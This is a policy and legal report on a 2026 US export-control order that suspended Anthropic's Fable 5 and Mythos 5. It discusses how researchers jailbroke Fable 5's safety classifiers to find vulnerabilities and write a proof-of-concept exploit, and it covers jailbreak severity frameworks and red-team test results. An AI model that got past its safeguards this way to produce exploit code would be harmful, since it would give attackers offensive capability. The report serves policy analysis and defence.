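# How governments restrict frontier AI models, and the terms on which they lift the restrictions

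## What a government restriction on an AI model is

A government restriction on an AI model is an order or a request from officials that stops, narrows or delays access to it. This report covers restrictions on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. In the American cases of 2026, officials were mostly worried about cybersecurity, because a model that can help a program's owner find and repair a flaw can also help an attacker find it.

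The central case began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which require a company to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a safeguard and made security commitments.

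### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keep the weights of their frontier models on servers and let people send requests to the models.

Most people use such a model through the developer's own apps, such as Anthropic's Claude.ai for conversation and Claude Code for programming. Customers can also connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API). The software sends text to the servers and gets an answer back, and the customer pays by the amount of text. At launch, Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Cloud companies resell this access to their own customers. Amazon's cloud business,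 AWS, offered Fable 5 from the day of its release (AWS, 2026), and Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered it.

A company can also come to depend on a restricted model indirectly, without having chosen it. A business that builds API calls into its sales platform or code-management system passes the model on to employees and customers who may never have heard of it. Some of these integrations adopt a developer's latest model automatically, so National Law Review advised companies to check model names, aliases and routing rules for any path that still led to Fable 5.

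Along all of these routes, the weights stay where they are. Users abroad get access to a capability but don't possess the technology, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. This makes export law somewhat hard to apply, but the restriction is easy to carry out because the developer can shut off access. According to an August 3 letter from five US senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), Anthropic received the June 12 order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and disabled both models for all users worldwide within hours. Anthropic's other models kept running.

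Unlike a hosted model, an open-weight model runs on its users' own machines, from weights that anyone can download, so neither its developer nor a government can switch it off. Officials can still forbid a developer to publish the next version, or forbid firms under their jurisdiction to use the current one, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded. Reddie gives this as the reason open-weight models have so far escaped US export licensing. A restriction on a hosted model may therefore push its customers towards an open-weight one that is harder to restrict. The letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand raises this fear about open-weight models from China.

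A developer that hosts its model can also restrict it without switching it off, by putting filters between the user and the model. One such filter is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, including its classifiers. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), written on the evening of the order, that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

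### Orders, requests, approval rules and a developer's own decision

A model may be unavailable, or available only to a few users, because of a binding order, a government request, a standing approval rule or the developer's own choice. These look the same to users, but they differ in who can end the restriction and whether the developer was free to refuse it.

A binding order puts a legal duty on a named company. The June 12 directive was such an order, and only the government could lift it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the directive and a US official then confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the reason for the order, a report of a jailbreak in Fable 5, but complied.

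A request carries no such duty. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. If that is right, officials sought much the same result through the requests and the order, and got it only through the order.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, is a harder example. On June 26 OpenAI released it to a short list of partners and held back the full public launch. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI did this at the US government's request. The senators wrote only that it followed discussions with the administration. According to a *New York Times* report republished by the Deccan Herald, OpenAI shared the model with companies the administration had approved. None of these accounts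 describes a legal order. But the controls on Fable 5 were still in force that day, and a company whose closest rival has just lost two products has good reason to agree to a request it could lawfully refuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the process his company thought optimal. In their letter, the senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they ask a company to modify a model and present an export control as the alternative, a fair question that applies to most requests a regulator makes.

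Officials can also press a company for access to a model without asking it to withhold the model. In late June, according to the same Deccan Herald report, the administration pressed Meta to begin submitting its models for federal review. Meta was then the only major US developer with no agreement to do so.

A standing approval rule binds every developer in some category before any particular model causes concern. The rule already requires permission, so no official has to write a letter. The United States has a similar rule in entry 4E091 of its export-control list, which requires a license for certain AI models. Reddie notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, does not currently enforce it.

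Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework in which developers may offer the government their "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. (A trusted partner is an organization that may use a model before, or instead of, the general public.) The order does not require developers to get approval, and a developer who stays out of the framework breaks no rule. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) called the events of June the beginnings of a regime that gives the government control over frontier releases. This may turn out to be right about what happens in practice, but it overstates the law as it stood in June, when officials were still working out how companies should submit their models and what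 standards to hold them to.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, two months before the order, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview and, by its own decision, did not plan to make it generally available. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Their task was to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

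Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons. In a few weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to get from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. These are Anthropic's reports about its own product, though it adds that the maintainers of all three programs have since patched the flaws. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon to developers less committed to safety, and it wanted to give defenders a head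 start.

The restriction also applied to access through resellers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the model in a single US region and only for organizations on an allow-list. A developer that hosts its model can therefore sell access through other companies and still decide who gets it.

On June 2 Anthropic widened the program to include about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements, but still withheld the model from everyone else. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to Anthropic's knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and declared its safeguards robust enough. Anthropic's launch post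 credits several months of work for this, which may well be true but fits poorly with the June 2 statement.

No government had ordered any of this, and Anthropic could have ended it at any time. Officials were still involved. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with them from the start and expanded the program after working with them and others for several weeks. Semafor also reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic announced a new form of the program, with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. The Glasswing members are moving into one of them.

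### One model released in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards and different permitted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the release, describes them as two configurations with the same underlying weights.

Fable 5 is the public version. Its classifiers check for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. Mythos 5 is the version for vetted users, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The Glasswing partners received it first, without the cyber safeguards, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

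Fable 5 is a general-purpose product, and it is weaker than Mythos 5 only when a classifier is triggered. According to Anthropic's early figures, that happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. On cyber tasks, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is doing the answering, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests of skills such as writing exploits. Short descriptions of the two models tend to mislead. Semafor called Fable 5 a weaker version of Mythos, and ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* called both of them security-focused models.

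The classifiers are much of what keeps the public from using Anthropic's strongest hacking capabilities, so a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 could alarm officials who had not publicly objected to its launch three days earlier. This also explains why the government cleared Mythos 5, the form with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5. Officials could rely on a list of known users for Mythos 5, but had to rely on the classifiers for Fable 5.

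Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors Anthropic released on September 1, are again one model in two forms, according to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

### The case in dates

| Date (2026) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models; Anthropic disables both for all users |
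| June 26 | The department clears Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions; Fable 5 stays off |
| June 30 | The department lifts the export controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide |

Accounts of how long the restriction lasted differ, mostly because they use different end dates. The controls were lifted 18 days after the order, which is the count the senators use, and Fable 5 returned after 19 days. The "two weeks" in Bove's headline and the "three weeks" in ITPro's article approximate the same interval, though two weeks is exact for the institutions that the department cleared on June 26.

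For some users, the restriction lasted longer than 19 days. On June 30, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to make Fable 5 available in its own apps and API the next day. It promised access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry only as quickly as possible. It was also still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

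## Deciding whether a safeguard failure justifies a restriction

The June 12 order followed a report that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials will hear of more such failures, because people keep looking for ways around the safeguards on every frontier model, and many of the failures will matter little. To tell which ones matter, an official needs answers to five questions:

1. What can the model do without its safeguards?
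2. How much of that does the failure expose?
3. Can people already get the same help from other models or tools?
4. How many people could exploit the failure, and how much skill would they need?
5. How fast can the developer repair it?

Neither a model's abilities nor a safeguard failure is enough on its own to justify a restriction, because the first test would restrict every strong model and the second would restrict nearly every model. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft advises judging a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorized access to data, and not by the technique alone.

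In June the US government had no settled way to decide whether a safeguard failure justified a restriction. Administration officials and Anthropic agreed during the dispute that the government lacked clear tools for assessing such incidents, according to *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting published by Компьютерное Обозрение. Officials had nonetheless made the decision in about a day.

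### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and resells its models. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on software code with known vulnerabilities and found a way to prompt the model that bypassed its safeguards. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 then identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Why Amazon ran the test and when it first told Anthropic remained unclear.

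Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). If those companies brought evidence of their own, it has not become public.

A demonstration like the one Fable 5 wrote is called a proof of concept. Defenders write them to show that a flaw is real and needs fixing, but an attacker may use one as a first step towards a working attack. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Her review isn't quite independent, because Anthropic picked her to read the report.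 But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says the capabilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

### Anthropic's comparison tests

After the order, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same things. It reports that many of them found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. It also reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of exploitation, including those three, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

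The Kimi K2.7 result should matter most to officials. Anyone can download that model, so an attacker could still have gotten this particular help if Fable 5 had been withdrawn.

However, the developer ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on the market. Anthropic's post gives the outcome but not the number of attempts each model needed. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries would count as able to find it, as would one that finds it every time, but the first is much less useful to an attacker.

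The comparison also has a limit that better reporting wouldn't remove. Code with known flaws is a good test of whether a safeguard fails, but it gives little evidence of what the model could do with code that nobody had examined, which is where Mythos is supposed to be exceptional. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from other models being able to match the outputs of one test. A more informative experiment would use the same technique on harder, unfamiliar code and compare Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5 and the weaker models.

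### What the government has said about its evidence

The government's public case consists mostly of statements about risk. In a letter to Anthropic seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the order was issued because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Neither statement included test results.

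Officials seem to have told Anthropic little more in private at first. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12, cited a national security threat without elaborating, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

The most serious allegation, and the hardest to assess, is that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected this. The Executive Brief, which relays the report, adds that it was unclear how officials had reached this suspicion or what supported it. Evidence that a hostile group had used the bypass would greatly strengthen the case for acting within hours, even if what the group obtained was modest, but an unsupported suspicion adds much less.

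The closest thing to a public technical finding by the government is secondhand. Anthropic states that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, tested Fable 5's original and repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. That doesn't mean they endorsed Anthropic's comparison tests, which concern what the failure exposed.

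### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's reason for calling the Amazon finding minor depends on which requests its classifiers block. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless along with the dangerous ones. It calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A user can get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behavior that the developer has good reason to block, but little else. Anthropic rates the severity of most of these as low to moderate. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors, so an attacker can reuse it for different purposes.

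Whether the Amazon finding belongs in the minor category depends partly on the comparison tests. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic treats finding vulnerabilities as low-risk when other models or tools can already find them, and as high-risk when they can't easily find them. It still blocks a large share of low-risk requests as part of the safety margin. If Anthropic's tests are right, finding the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report was low-risk by this standard.

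The proof of concept is harder to describe as "minor", because the same post lists exploit development among high-risk activities and states that Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A single demonstration, reproducible by a small model like Haiku 4.5, is far from a finished weapon, but it is closer to what the classifiers are meant to stop than that word suggests.

According to Anthropic, nobody had publicly reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, later looked for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 and three other models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard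 Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on the other two models without finding any.

FAR.AI published these results on July 29, after Anthropic had repaired the classifier, so they can't show how the original version would have performed. A determined attacker may also know undocumented techniques. Even so, these results are much better evidence for or against Fable 5's overall robustness than a single bypass is.

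### A proposed severity score

On June 30, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common framework for rating jailbreaks. The first detailed draft, which Anthropic published in July, scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models already give the same help | The output significantly speeds up even expert attackers |
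| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

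The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example because the developer has no near-term remedy, but they may not lower it.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then, it would have scored as severe, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

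In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a later version. It keeps essentially the same four criteria and scores each from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, capability gain again limits how much the other scores can count. A three on that criterion means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. A zero means that developers should still deal with the jailbreak, but under their ordinary policies.

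This is the closest thing so far to a framework agreed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it isn't a finished standard. The Forum invited comments on version 1.0 until December 21 and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

On Anthropic's draft scale, a finding with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other criteria. The finding in the Amazon report would get that rating if weaker models could reproduce everything in the report. But the public evidence that they could comes mainly from Anthropic, and covers only what the researchers obtained. If the same technique could have exposed harder vulnerabilities in other code, the gain would be higher, and the other criteria would matter.

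Breadth would probably score above zero, since the researchers found several vulnerabilities and the draft reserves zero for a technique that works on only one. How far above zero is unclear, because neither Amazon nor the government has published the number or types of vulnerabilities, or said whether the technique also worked for other offensive tasks, such as writing malware.

The evidence on ease of weaponization is mixed. Anthropic described the jailbreak to officials as relatively simple, which suggests a high score. But the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that Moussouris described a multistage process in which the researchers generated test scripts that could then become proof-of-concept code. That suggests more human work, and a proof of concept may need further work before it can damage a real target. Without knowing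 the number of steps and failed attempts, an outsider can't choose between a low score and a fairly high one.

The technique's discoverability changed within days. It could have scored close to zero while only Amazon and the people Amazon had told knew about it, unless it was so simple that others were bound to find it. It deserved a full score once news reports described it, although Fable 5 was offline by then. Evidence for the suspicion about a Chinese-linked group would support a higher score from the start.

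So the likely result is CJS-0, but it depends on a capability-gain score that nobody outside the dispute has publicly verified. If that score is wrong, the public record isn't detailed enough to set the other three scores precisely and assign a level. An official with the full Amazon report could have scored the case more reliably and asked CAISI to repeat the comparison.

Somebody other than the developer should also measure how much a failure helps attackers beyond what they can already get elsewhere. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that AI companies have incentives to play down the severity of what outside researchers find. Gleave, a co-author, runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, and reports that they listen but contest severity. Anthropic's draft is open to the same suspicion because it came out just after the dispute and, by Anthropic's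 own tests, gives the lowest possible level to the failure that had taken Fable 5 off the market. I don't think this discredits the principle, since help that an attacker can already get elsewhere does add little danger.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The case for acting early starts with the underlying model's abilities, which nobody in this dispute denies. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the same abilities from Fable 5's users, and researchers had found a gap in them within days of release. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to far more dangerous capabilities were imminent.

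On this view, officials don't need to show that the first jailbreak was harmful, because it is a warning about the next one. Suspending a model unnecessarily is the lesser mistake, since a government can restore the model but can't undo an intrusion by a foreign intelligence service. CIA Director John Ratcliffe expressed this fear most dramatically on June 30, the day the department lifted the controls. He said it was "not misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", Daily Sabah reports. Given its timing, the remark is better evidence of how officials saw the stakes than of what information they had on June 12.

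The comparison with nuclear weapons also leaves out defensive uses. Software companies need to find vulnerabilities in order to fix them, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Suspending a model therefore does some harm to security. That harm was probably smaller for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, because Fable 5's classifiers already blocked a good deal of routine defensive work.

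A further objection is that no known model resists every jailbreak, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies a restriction would block them all. Later tests support this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which they aren't in practice, about fifty would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra.

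One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That is a sensible reason to treat Fable 5 differently from a weaker model with worse safeguards. But it means the test actually had two conditions, a jailbreak and a dangerous underlying model, and a model can meet both even when the jailbreak gives no access to its dangerous capabilities. Once other developers' models reach the same level, they would also qualify for restriction after the first trivial bypass.

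The time a repair takes also affects how much uncertainty an official should tolerate. The government has little reason to suspend a whole model if the developer can close the gap in an hour, but a repair that takes weeks leaves users exposed until it is finished. On June 12 Anthropic was still disputing that the failure was serious, though it had a new classifier ready by June 30. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials could reasonably count a refusal to repair against a developer. But 90 minutes was not enough time to find out how dangerous the failure was, and a short suspension with a date for reviewing the evidence would have addressed the same fear and done less harm if the fear proved wrong.

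## Choosing a legal power in the United States

On June 12 the Commerce Department used the quickest form of export control, a letter to a single company, to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic took both offline within hours. The letter's legal basis is weaker than this quick compliance suggests, because export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, and a hosted model doesn't move when somebody uses it.

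### Export law and the is-informed letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president broad power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Earlier export statutes expired unless Congress renewed them, but ECRA has no end date, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), the Act wrote BIS's long-standing policies into permanent law.

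The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) work partly through a public list of products. Each entry has a control number, which an exporter can use to look up whether a product needs a license for a given country. Other rules, in Part 744, depend on who will use a product and for what purpose, and can require a license even for a product that isn't on the list.

Under Part 744, BIS can send a single company a confidential "is-informed" letter saying that a particular kind of transaction now needs a license. The requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters typically concern particular customers that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and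 a broader public restriction often follows. The June 12 letter named two products but no customers, and it covered every foreign person.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a license to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could apply through BIS's ordinary online licensing portal. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or withdrawing it.

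The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply, Dawn reports. This helps explain why Anthropic obeyed an order whose legal basis many lawyers doubted. A company that keeps operating while it argues its case risks prosecution if it loses.

### The provision on emerging technology

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two provisions. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. The provision, as published on FindLaw, requires the secretary to control exports of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and expressly permits interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore authorized individual letters for this purpose, and the department did not have to publish a rule first.

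The phrase "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" is harder for the department to satisfy. That subsection requires several departments to identify the technologies that need control. They must consider how well export controls would limit a technology's spread to foreign countries, and give the public notice and a chance to comment. On the most natural reading, the government identifies a technology before controlling it, and a letter is a quick way to impose the control.

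Nobody has shown that the government took the first step for these models. Fable 5 had been public for only three days on June 12, too short a time for public comment on the model itself. The government might have identified some wider category earlier, but HEAL Security's account of the letter mentions none. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what entitled the department to skip the interagency and public process, if it had done so.

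The Commerce Department could argue that an "interim" control is meant to come before the full process has finished. That would be sensible for an emergency power, but the same sentence of the statute limits interim controls to technology already identified. According to Dawn, an export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, so there is also no earlier practice to consult.

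Skipping the process also meant that officials did not have to consider whether a control could keep the capability from foreign users, as an interagency review would have required. Anthropic's later tests suggest that a control could not have done so for what the Amazon researchers obtained, because a downloadable model gave the same help.

### The provision on military intelligence

Lutnick's other authority was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a provision of the EAR about foreign military intelligence. It came from BIS's rule *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), which carried out ECRA's instruction to control exports connected with foreign military intelligence services.

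Paragraph (a) of section 744.22 applies to every exporter. According to Pocket Law's copy, *Section 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, a company needs a license if it has "knowledge" that an item is intended, even in part, for a military-intelligence use or user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or any country in groups E:1 and E:2.

Under paragraph (b), the one in the letter, BIS may tell a company that it needs a license for specific transactions because BIS itself sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a user. The requirement could therefore apply to Anthropic even if it did not know or suspect that a Chinese intelligence agency was among its customers.

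Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk, but objects to the order's scope. The provision is tied to particular countries, and in Mayer Brown's view BIS had no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also finds the choice of provision odd and adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

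The official text supports the objection to the order's reach, because the rule covers only a defined set of users, even across borders. BIS now applies paragraph (a) to military-intelligence users of the named countries "wherever located", so it can cover a Chinese agency's office in a third country. But outside the named countries, it covers only entities identified in another paragraph of the section.

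The government's best reply is the risk of "diversion". An intelligence officer can open an account through a company in a friendly country, and a developer that can't check nationality in real time is unlikely to notice. This risk would justify extending the restrictions beyond customers who give an address in China or Russia. It is a much weaker reason to cover Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company had hired and could identify. Nationality is also a poor test for diversion, since a front company can be American.

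### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even with a sound finding of risk, BIS has power only over exports, reexports and transfers of items that the EAR cover. To reach ordinary users, the order has to satisfy several definitions that determine whether typing a question into Fable 5 involves any of these.

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. A model's weights fit best under technology, which ECRA defines as information "necessary" (in the EAR, "required") for developing, producing or using some other item. Plans for a missile part qualify, because a factory needs them to make the part. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name any item for which the two Claude models were necessary. The letter also treated the models themselves as the controlled item, which Commerce had never done. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but that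 wording goes back at least to 1996.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might avoid restriction at this stage because the EAR exempt widely disseminated software. But Anthropic had sold access widely without ever distributing the model itself, which weakens this argument. Anthropic would be safer arguing that users never receive the model at all, though it can't easily argue both.

In its plainest sense, exporting an item means sending or taking it out of the United States. Anthropic would be exporting Fable 5's weights if it copied them to a server in Canada. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, only the question and the answer cross the border.

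In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. An agency can change its position, but it would normally be expected to explain why. The letter to Anthropic seems a strange place to abandon a position that the cloud industry relies on.

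The order relies on the concept of a deemed export to cover foreign nationals inside the United States, since nothing crosses the border. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer studies controlled blueprints in San Francisco, that legally counts as an export to Canada. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons for this purpose.

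Commerce's authority then depends on what counts as a "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone isn't one, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review applies this reasoning to Fable 5, whose users send prompts and receive answers but never see the weights, architecture or source code. On that view, Commerce had no authority over foreign users inside the United States, however dangerous the model was.

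The government might respond that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation without seeing its weights, as Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review argues that this possibility shouldn't make answering a user's question a release, because the EAR don't treat ordinary software that way. They exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

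The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be cheaper than reverse engineering and may transfer more of what makes a product valuable. But these differences bear more on whether the rule is wise than on what it currently covers. The rule would also be a poor fit for the June order, which officials defended by citing fears of hacking rather than copying.

Unlike Anthropic's users, employees who work directly with the weights receive the technology, so the deemed-export theory probably holds for the foreign employees among them if the weights are a controlled item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law. He also finds it awkward that the government's power is strongest over some of the researchers it might need to repair the model.

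### The best argument for the government

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face. He does not always side with the administration. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that he filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. He wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer which provisions it cited.

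His most useful idea for the government is to consider the model's answers rather than the model itself. Suppose Fable 5 tells a user abroad how to build a working exploit, and suppose the EAR control equipment or software for that kind of attack. The answer might then be "technology", because it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item. The user clearly receives the answer, so the problem with release does not arise.

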